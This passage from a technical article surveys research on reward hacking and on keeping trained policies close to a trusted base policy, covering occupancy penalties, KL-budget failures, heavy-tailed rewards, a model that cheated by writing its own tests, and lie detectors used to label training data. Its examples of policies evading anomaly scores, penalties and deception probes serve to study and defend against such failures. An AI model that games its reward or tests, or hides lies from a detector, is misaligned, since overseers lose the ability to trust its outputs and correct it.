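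If a proxy has r = 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy that raises this proxy by 2 standard deviations must have a χ² of at least 4, because the same inequality caps the proxy gain at √χ². At χ² = 4 the guaranteed true gain is (2 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or 1.0 standard deviation. The guarantee falls to zero at χ² of about 11.1, and at χ² = 25 the bound is (2 − 0.6 × 5)/0.8, or −1.25. A negative bound means only that the theorem can't rule out a fall in the true reward.

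Maximising the bound is equivalent to maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy. The theorem thus determines how heavily to penalise departures from normal behaviour, from no penalty for a perfectly correlated proxy to a heavy one for a weakly correlated proxy. This makes precise the argument that penalising untypical behaviour keeps a system where its proxy can be trusted. A policy can always secure a bound of zero by copying the base policy, but Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which no policy has a higher bound, even though some policy beats the base policy on both rewards.

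The theorem also needs r, which can't be computed without the true reward. Engineers could estimate r if they can have people assess a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but otherwise they have to guess.

### A detector retrained alongside the policy

No one can list how often a policy visits each state of a traffic simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio μ(x)/μ₀(x) with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. If the discriminator were trained perfectly on equal amounts of both, its output d(x) would be the natural logarithm of the ratio. For behaviour three times as common under the new policy, d(x) would be about 1.1.

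Each round of the algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), starts by collecting runs from both policies and training the discriminator on them. It then estimates χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the new policy's runs. Next it subtracts from the proxy reward at each step a penalty proportional to

λ/√χ² × (e^d − 1),

and updates the policy on the adjusted reward. The next round begins with fresh runs and more training for the discriminator. For a penalty based on KL divergence, the algorithm subtracts λd instead.

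The discriminator's output is an anomaly score that depends on both policies, whereas −log p(f(x)) depends only on how common x is in the trusted data. Behaviour that is rare under the base policy incurs no extra penalty while it stays equally rare under the new one, but the penalty grows as the new policy does more of it.

Retraining the discriminator also removes a weakness of the image detectors, which stayed fixed while the search looked for their errors. If a policy starts to repeat a behaviour that the discriminator wrongly scores as normal, the next round's data will contain many examples of it, labelled as coming from the new policy. The discriminator can then learn to recognise the behaviour, provided that the inputs it receives distinguish that behaviour from the base policy's.

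The technique comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. Their method trains a policy to match a demonstrator's occupancy measure, guided by a discriminator trained to tell the two apart. In 2018 Bingyi Kang and colleagues combined the method with a task reward, so that human examples could help a policy explore. Pure imitation rewards the policy only for resembling the demonstrator. Adding a proxy reward gives it an incentive to differ in ways that raise that reward and that the discriminator fails to detect.

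Laidlaw and colleagues had to cap the penalty at each step, because the exponential could become so large that training broke down. The cap weakens the penalty for the most unusual behaviour, where the theorem relies on it most. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller made little difference to the results.

### What the penalty achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on occupancy measures with penalties on actions alone, which add up how much the new policy's choices differ from the trusted policy's in the states the new policy visits. Besides the three simulators, they used a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, and higher (less negative) is better.

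| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Penalty on actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on states, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| Penalty on states, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
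| Penalty on states and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Penalty on states and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than the base policy it was supposed to improve on. With a χ² penalty on states and actions, every policy beat the base policy. In the insulin simulator, the penalised policy closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, and in the traffic simulator about 84%. In the epidemic simulator, the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap, because staying close to past government strategies prevented the worst outcomes but also most of the possible improvement.

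The figures are for the best penalty strength tried, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. An engineer who needs a proxy can't do that, and the choice matters. On insulin, the χ² penalty on states and actions gave −164.0 at the lowest strength, −47.5 at twenty times the lowest, and −113.3 at a hundred times the lowest. The last result is well below the base policy. A very heavy penalty should return the policy to the base policy, so errors in the estimated penalty or trouble with the optimisation probably caused that result.

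In traffic, penalising actions worked almost as well as penalising occupancy, even though action distances had barely identified the stopped car in Pan and colleagues' test. The two studies used different trusted policies, but that is probably not the full explanation. A detector has to rank finished policies, some of which differ from the trusted one in harmless ways. A penalty only has to outweigh the reward gained by each step away from the base policy, and in this simulator training began from a copy of that policy. The χ² penalty on actions left the true reward at −50.84 thousand at a moderate strength, but gave −1.29 thousand at two and a half times that strength. A measure that is poor at recognising bad policies may therefore still work as a penalty, if engineers know how strong to make it.

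### How near-normal doses led to abnormal glucose

On insulin, penalising differences from the base policy's actions prevented the disaster, but no penalty strength produced a policy better than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show why with a policy whose doses were close to the base policy's. Because the proxy made insulin expensive, the policy tended to give slightly less of it. No single dose looked odd, but a patient receives 288 doses a day, and each small shortfall leaves the glucose level a little higher for the next decision. As a result, the typical level ended up far outside the healthy range.

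Comparing actions did not detect this because, at each step, it measures only whether the base policy would choose a similar dose at the patient's current glucose level, not whether the base policy would have let glucose rise that high. An occupancy measure includes the glucose level, which the base policy seldom lets rise that far, so penalising differences in occupancy discourages the drift.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For a penalty of any strength built on a standard family of divergences between action distributions, they construct a case in which a policy raises the penalised objective but lowers the true reward. The construction resembles a room with a one-way door. The true reward is +1 inside the room and −1 outside it, and the proxy reverses these values. Other states, where the two rewards agree, keep the overall correlation positive. At each step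 the base policy goes through the door with a small probability, and the new policy with twice that probability.

With a discount factor of 0.99, those probabilities are 1% and 2%. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices in the room is 0.004 nats, but because neither policy comes back after leaving, the room's share of the discounted time spent on either side of the door falls from a half to a third. If r is 0.8, the proxy return rises by 0.033 and the true return falls by the same amount. A KL penalty on actions would need a λ above 250 to prevent this. The χ² penalty on occupancy, at the strength the theorem prescribes, is 0.063, about twice what the new policy gains. The contrast between the two penalties grows with longer horizons, because smaller differences in action then have the same effect on where the policy ends up.

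The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when nothing accumulates between decisions, as when a language model gives a single answer to a prompt. They can differ when a system takes many steps in a changing environment, as the insulin pump does.

### Divergence measured on features

The theorem requires the divergence over full states and actions, but a detector usually measures features of them. Write L(x) for the ratio μ(x)/μ₀(x). Its average under the base policy is 1, and its variance under the base policy is exactly χ². Now suppose that the detector records only f(x). Every x with the same features falls into one group, and the ratio for the group is the base policy's average of L within it. Replacing numbers with their group averages can't increase their variance, so χ², like the KL divergence, is never larger over features than over full behaviour. The standard decomposition of variance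 gives the difference:

χ²(full) = χ²(features) + the average variance of L within groups.

The last term is the change in behaviour that the features don't capture, and it can be arbitrarily large even when the first term is zero. If the trusted warehouse robot pushed through people on 1% of runs, and a new policy does so on every run while keeping to normal speed and the usual aisle, the full χ² is 99 but the χ² measured on speed and aisle is 0.

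A low divergence over features therefore does not guarantee the bound. In the example with r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2, an engineer who put a measured feature divergence of 4 into the formula would conclude that the true reward had risen by at least 1.0. If the full divergence were 25, the correct lower bound would be −1.25. This error always makes the policy look safer than the theorem justifies. A discriminator has the same limitation, because it can only estimate divergence over the inputs it receives.

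Measuring divergence over a reduced set of features gives the same guarantee if those features determine both the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues make this point about states, which are enough when neither reward depends on the action, and the same proof works for any features that determine both rewards. Engineers can check this for the proxy, since they wrote it. Checking it for the true reward is harder, because they use a proxy only when they can't write the true reward down. They don't need its formula, but they do need to be confident that nothing outside the measured features affects what they care about, which is a strong claim about a hospital patient or a city.

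### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

A follow-up from 2026 examines how much protection the algorithm gives in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy, and train for the worst of them. For each policy, an imaginary opponent picks the reward on which that policy does worst, and training looks for the policy whose worst result is best. The opponent's choice has an exact solution, and the worst-case true gain is

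r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

where g is the proxy gain and both gains are in the same units as before. The new element is the subtraction of g² inside the root. A policy can't raise the proxy by g without a divergence of at least g², and this formula charges only for divergence beyond that minimum.

With r = 0.8 and g = 2, the worst case is a gain of 1.6 at χ² = 4 and −1.15 at χ² = 25, compared with 1.0 and −1.25 under Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. Both formulas reach zero at χ² of about 11.1. They reach zero together for every r and g, because each is positive exactly when g is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²). The new formula therefore gives tighter bounds and leads training to different policies, but it rules out reward hacking for exactly the same policies as the old one.

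Liu and colleagues also found that the original code had hardly trained its discriminator. In traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4. A discriminator that gives every input even odds has a loss of 2 × log 2, or 1.39, so this one was doing little better than guessing. When Liu and colleagues used many more updates per round, the loss fell below 0.2. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator against exact ratios and found a good match, but that check was in the insulin simulator. The traffic result from Laidlaw and colleagues is therefore harder to interpret, because the penalty that stopped the reward hacking may have been a poor estimate of the divergence in the theorem.

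The table shows results from Liu and colleagues' runs, including the original algorithm with its discriminator fully trained. The worst-case figures are normalised so that the trusted policy scores zero, and they exclude behaviour that the trusted policy never showed.

| Simulator | Trusted policy | Original algorithm | Original, discriminator fully trained | Worst-case training | Worst case, original | Worst case, worst-case training |
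|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The methods earn similar true rewards, and the original algorithm is still the best in the traffic and tomato environments. But in the epidemic simulator it fell below the trusted policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and contradicts their earlier result in the same simulator. Fully training the discriminator raised the true reward in the epidemic and insulin simulators and lowered it in the other two environments. A more accurate penalty also discourages departures from the trusted policy that happen to be good, which may be why full training did not help everywhere.

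The worst cases improved a great deal, especially in traffic and the epidemic, but all remain below zero. None of these policies had a guarantee against reward hacking at the values of r that Liu and colleagues used, although nearly all did better than the trusted policy on the true reward. The evidence for their success is therefore experimental. Their true rewards were much higher than the lowest that the correlation permits, but a designer could not have known that in advance.

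The designers also did not know the real correlation, r. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. This method does not use the true reward, but it does not measure the real correlation either. In the traffic and tomato environments, values of 0.3 to 0.4 gave the best worst-case results. Lower values made training too cautious, and higher values made it rely too much on the proxy.

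One version of the method did produce worst cases above zero. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, which gives the imaginary opponent far fewer rewards to choose from. When the features came from the proxy reward, the worst case was +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the epidemic. When Liu and colleagues recalculated with the features in the true reward, which include commute time in traffic and political cost in the epidemic, the worst cases for the same two policies fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

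## A language model kept close to its base model

Chatbot developers routinely penalise distance from a trusted policy. They first train a base model to predict text that people wrote. They then use reinforcement learning to make its answers score well with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If this second stage goes too far, the chatbot can produce nonsense that the reward model rates highly. To prevent this, most implementations penalise KL divergence from the base model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

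### The base model as a detector

For an answer y to a prompt x, the penalised reward is

R(x, y) − λ × [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)],

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the base model. The term −log π₀(y|x) is the usual anomaly score, with the base model as the model of normal behaviour. The term log π(y|x) offsets part of it when the new model spreads its probability over many answers.

This detector reads every word, so two different answers never have the same features. A chatbot therefore can't do exactly what the warehouse robot did, which was to push through people while its detector recorded only speed and aisle. If the penalty is misleading, the cause is the base model's probabilities.

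If the base model does something with probability q, a policy that always does it has a divergence from it of at least log(1/q). A limit of 10 nats therefore rules out consistently doing anything that the base model does less than once in about 22,000 tries. At 20 nats, the threshold is once in about 485 million tries.

### Close to the imitation, far from the person

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, asked what the penalty guarantees when the base model only imitates people the developers trust. They start from the fact that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns within 5 km of a third are at most 10 km apart. A policy can therefore be close to the base model, and the base model close to the trusted people, without the policy being close to those people.

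Suppose a bank clerk never reads a customer's password out to a caller, and an imitation of the clerk does so once in a thousand calls. The divergence from the clerk to the imitation is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it. But the divergence from the new policy to the clerk is infinite, because the policy sometimes reads out a password and the clerk never does.

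Ordinary training does little to correct this error. An imitation is trained to predict what people did, which reduces the divergence from the person to the imitation. That divergence is an average over the person's own behaviour, so giving a one-in-a-thousand chance to something the clerk never does adds only 0.001 nats. The penalty uses the divergence from the policy to the imitation, which is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for a policy that reads out the password on every call. If the policy were compared with the real clerk instead, the divergence would be infinite.

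### What a new event makes possible

Cohen and colleagues then prove that an ideal imitator makes errors of this kind whenever something new happens. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that might be generating the person's actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts the data. No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, but theorists use it as a standard of careful, open-minded prediction.

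An event here is anything that a program can recognise in the history so far, such as the arrival of the first message dated 2031. Its complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. Under the theorem, once an event has occurred for the first time, some policy earns reward as close to the maximum as one likes while its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the system's life stays within a limit. The limit is a constant plus an amount that depends on the complexity of the event, the complexity of the reward function and a number that fixes the target reward, but not on how the trusted people behaved.

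The proof adds an instruction to each program that predicts the person, so that the program predicts as before until the event occurs and then predicts whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If the instruction takes n bits, the altered program starts with 2⁻ⁿ of the original's weight. Earlier data can't favour either program, because their predictions are identical until the event. When the event occurs, at least 2⁻ⁿ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict reward-maximising behaviour. A policy that switches to that behaviour then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most n × log 2, or about 0.69n nats.

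With an instruction of 1,000 bits, the KL divergence from the base model is at most 693 nats, whether the system acts ten times or ten million times. A divergence that large would exceed a budget of 20 nats for a single conversation, but spread over ten million actions it averages only about 0.00007 nats per action. The theorem is therefore more worrying for agents that run for a long time than for chatbots that answer one question.

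More training data helps surprisingly little. It leaves fewer simple events that have yet to occur, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Time alone supplies such events, because "step one billion" takes hardly more words to describe than "step one million". A policy doesn't have to cause the event, and can copy the base model without penalty until a suitable one occurs, then switch.

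This is dangerous only if the reward is flawed so that nearly maximal reward means bad behaviour, and training is strong enough to find that behaviour. If both conditions hold and the budget is large enough for the switch, the best policy within the budget gets at least as much reward as the policy in the proof, so it is dangerous too. The assumption about the imitator is the least likely to hold in practice, because a real network may generalise more narrowly than Solomonoff induction and give almost no weight to "the same as before until this event, then something else". Still, the failure occurs even with an ideal imitator, so developers can't assume that better imitation will fix it.

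Some other measures of distance do worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even when the base policy is the trusted person rather than an imitation. Under any finite KL budget, by contrast, anything impossible for the base policy stays impossible.

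### The cost of starting a pattern

The same thing can happen without Solomonoff induction, because language models tend to continue whatever pattern a text has begun. Suppose a base model starts some odd pattern with probability 1/1,000, and once the pattern has begun, continues it at each step with probability 0.99. A policy that always starts the pattern and continues it fifty times has a divergence of

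log 1,000 + 50 × log(1/0.99) = 6.91 + 0.50,

or about 7.4 nats. Fifty-one unrelated oddities, each with probability 1/1,000, would cost 352 nats.

The first step accounts for nearly all of the total anomaly score. It scores 6.9 nats, while each later step scores 0.01, less than an ordinary word choice usually does. An operator watching the scores would see one spike, followed by behaviour that looks more normal than usual. Extending the pattern to 500 continuations raises the total only to 11.9 nats and lowers the average from about 0.15 nats per step to 0.02.

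### A teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. One copy of the model played a student in a conversation, and the policy being trained played the teacher, with the unaltered Mixtral as its base model. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

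The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat of divergence but could not find a good setting. When the penalty was low, the reward far outweighed it once the policy had found a high-reward strategy. When it was high, the policy learned nothing. They switched to a hard limit, building the network so that the divergence over a whole conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student, played by Mixtral, then tended to say nothing back, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. A warm reply could score up to 1 but took more tokens. For example, in 240 tokens, friendly exchanges of 40 tokens each would score 6 points in total if every reply were rated perfect, while silent exchanges of 8 tokens each would score 15. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns.

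As in the switching calculation, most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies, with very little after that. The policies limited to 10 nats did not have enough to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but they used nearly all of their budget to move towards silence.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won.

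| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| Budget 10 against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The teacher's behaviour became worse and simpler when it had more room to optimise. Cohen and colleagues trained the policies further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence available per token. The teacher was silent about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, although a lower divergence per token might be expected to make it look more normal. It was also silent more often with 20 nats over 512 tokens than with 10 nats over 256, even though both budgets allow the same divergence per token. They conclude that developers should track the total divergence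 rather than the divergence per token.

They also argue that the policy had moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of 1 in 22,000, and they find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess about the training data, and the argument is strongest for a policy that falls silent almost every time. If the budget-10 teacher fell silent in only half of its conversations, such silence would have to occur in fewer than about one in two billion real conversations to push the divergence from real teachers above 10 nats by itself.

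The experiment left part of the theory untested. In the proof, the policy's behaviour is simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for a different reason, and Cohen and colleagues say they did not confirm the link between high reward and simplicity. The policy in the experiment also did not wait for an unprecedented event. With one base model and one task, they did show that reinforcement learning can find a simple pattern that the base model readily continues and can settle into it within a tight budget.

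A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to adversarial images, where the faulty reward corresponds to the wrong label and the KL budget to the limit on pixel changes. The same reader suggested checking that conversations look normal in summary as well as word by word. This check would add nothing if the same base model supplied the probabilities of the summaries, because the divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between the full texts. It could help if developers fitted a separate model to summaries of real conversations, where a summary like "the teacher never spoke" would be very rare.

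### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also fail when the base model is perfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the error is very large under the base model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Rare values can then be enormous, as with personal wealth or stock-market returns. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, this chance falls at least as fast as some decaying exponential.

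If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. This policy almost always behaves like the base model, but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high reward.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a policy raises that probability to 10/t. At t = 1,000, the chance rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The table compares this error with a light-tailed one that exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

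| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Heavy tail: gain in average reward | Heavy tail: KL (nats) | Light tail: gain in average reward | Light tail: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy that aims for rarer and more extreme errors keeps its gain in reward while its KL divergence from the base model shrinks toward zero. With the light tail, extreme outputs are so improbable under the base model that the divergence stays at about one nat per point of reward.

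If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence from the base model shrinks to zero earns no more of it than the base model does. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to improve catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward is also heavy-tailed, it could fall without limit. Their companion post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that such a policy would be hard to distinguish from the base model by its behavior. In the second row of the table, an observer would have to read about 100,000 outputs to expect to see one extreme output.

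Light tails alone do not make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails if the reward model is accurate on very good and very bad answers but erratic on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to mediocre answers that the reward model overrates, and selecting harder for score will stop improving quality. This may be why other researchers have seen true performance fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models appear to have light tails.

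Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the other scores looked light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for inputs that Starling would rate highly. The best one scored 2.24, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so more extreme ones may exist.

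Heavy tails are more plausible when reward depends on events outside the model. The companion post's examples are an agent rewarded according to its profits, a simulator bug that produces values thousands of times too large, and a judge whom the policy can manipulate into writing a huge number. An obvious fix is to limit the reward to a fixed range, but a trading agent would then have no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses beyond the limits of that range.

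Limiting the reward would not prevent the failure that Cohen and colleagues describe, because their theorem already assumes a reward between 0 and 1. Each score in the Mixtral experiment was also in that range. Conversely, using a perfect imitation of a trusted person as the base policy would not prevent catastrophic Goodhart, because Kwa and colleagues' result holds for any base policy with heavy-tailed rewards.

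### Changing the divergence or the reward

In the heavy-tailed example, the χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their simulators rises from about 100,000 at a threshold of 1,000 to about 100 million at a threshold of 1,000,000, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed divergence budget at any order above 1 limits how far the proxy reward can rise, though this doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

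They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Because ordinary reward models look light-tailed, they made the tails heavy by raising each score to a power while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, so the ranking of answers stays the same but the gaps between the top scores grow enormously. A stronger reward model that was not used in training stood in for the true reward. Under a KL penalty, its scores rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base model. Under higher-order Rényi penalties, the two reward models agreed more closely. Zhang and colleagues saw the same benefit when the extreme rewards came from attacks on the reward model's weaknesses, which suggests that light tails on ordinary text may not be enough to prevent the problem.

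With unmodified rewards, a strong enough KL penalty can stop reward hacking, but it can also stop the model from learning the task. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks by supplying its own test function. Without a penalty, it did so in 49.8% of its answers under the prompt used in training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so it missed most of what training was meant to teach it. A different method suppressed the cheating and kept the accuracy gain.

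Other researchers have tried to make the reward more trustworthy. The method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it stops overrating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the network is changed slightly, on the theory that reward models are more accurate there. It outperformed a KL penalty on several tasks, including one where the policy could otherwise learn to fool a judge. These experiments concern everyday reward hacking and don't test what an agent would do after an unprecedented event.

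### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the base model with an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator underestimates how likely the person it imitates is to take any given action. It keeps a set of models of the person that remain plausible given the data, and it gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns.

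Suppose one plausible model predicts that the person turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator turns left 60% of the time and right 30%, and the other 10% of the time it asks the person to choose. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

If the plausible set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. For every action, the KL penalty to the imitator is then at least as large as the penalty to the person would be. This guarantees that a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The bank clerk's imitator would give zero probability to reading out a password, so a policy with any chance of doing so would exceed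 every finite KL limit. Designers can enlarge the plausible set until the chance that it always contains the true model is as close to certainty as they like, provided that the true model was among the candidates at the start.

A larger set also means more disagreement and more requests for help. The requests become rarer with experience, and the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda ran a toy version in which the person chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator starts with about half a million models of her taste. Over 32,768 time steps, many of which required no choice, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

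Nobody knows how to do this for a language model. Tracking every plausible model of human writing is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments. An ensemble of a few networks might approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the networks might all omit the same possibility. The approach also limits what a system can achieve. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that it works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that people can recognise a cured disease or a won chess game even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

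Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL penalty and instead make the agent wary of novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose far more from change than it could gain. When something new happens, the agent's experience can't rule out that −L will follow, so its estimate of future reward drops. If the estimate falls below a fixed level, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. The open-mindedness that let a policy get past the KL penalty after a new event now leads the agent to ask for supervision.

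Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never brings about a given simple event on its own before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles both the required L and their upper bound on the expected number of handovers to a mentor. The agent learns to perform at least about as well as its best mentor. Like its predecessors, it is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it would pass up a harmless breakthrough that no mentor could have made. If it had already built a successor without the same restrictions, a mentor who took over might be unable to stop the successor.

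## A lie detector used to label training data

Reward models learn from human raters who compare a chatbot's answers. A plausible lie can win a comparison because raters seldom have time to check it. According to the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, closely examining one transcript of an AI programming session for deception could cost thousands of dollars. Developers could save money by running a lie detector over all the answers and having experts check only the ones it flags.

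Many AI safety researchers distrust this idea. In a 2022 remark quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are only harder to detect. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests which effect is stronger when the detector influences only the labels.

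### The dataset, the detector and the labellers

Cundy and Gleave used large language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a phone app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one reports that all is well and usage is up 12%. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

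The detector is a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot. When the chatbot reads an answer, the probe computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's middle-layer activations at the last token and converts it into a probability that the answer is a lie. Cundy and Gleave trained the probe on a correctly labeled 5% of the dataset, and it reached an AUROC of 99.3%. They could set the true positive rate anywhere from about 35% to nearly 100% by moving the probe's threshold, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging more than 10% of truthful answers.

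A simple rule stands in for the human labellers. A lie that the detector misses earns a reward of 2, a truthful answer earns 1, and a lie that it flags earns −1. The rule picks one answer from each pair at random, with odds that depend on the difference in reward. It picks an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time. The detector influences training only through these choices.

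### When lying pays

Suppose the detector catches a share t of lies, and a policy lies without regard to the detector. Its average reward is

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t.

The truth earns a reward of 1, so lying earns more on average only if t, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. At t = 0.7, the average lie earns −0.1. The labeller also usually prefers the truth at that detection rate, picking the lie in about 30% of pairs. In general, the labeller picks the lie in a fraction 0.73 − 0.61t of pairs, which exceeds half only when t is below about 0.38.

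The same formula shows why a developer would want the detector. In an example from Cundy and Gleave, 10% of answers are lies, and a cheap detector catches 80% of the lies while flagging 5% of truthful answers. Experts would have to check about 15% of all answers, including those needed to train the detector. If they checked the same number at random, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and lies would receive an average reward of about 1.5, compared with −0.4 when the detector is used.

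All this assumes that t stays the same during training. But a policy's reward depends on how often the detector catches the lies that the policy itself tells. If the policy learns to tell only lies the detector misses, it gets a reward of 2 every time, even if the detector catches 95% of the lies in the dataset.

### Learning from its own answers or from other people's

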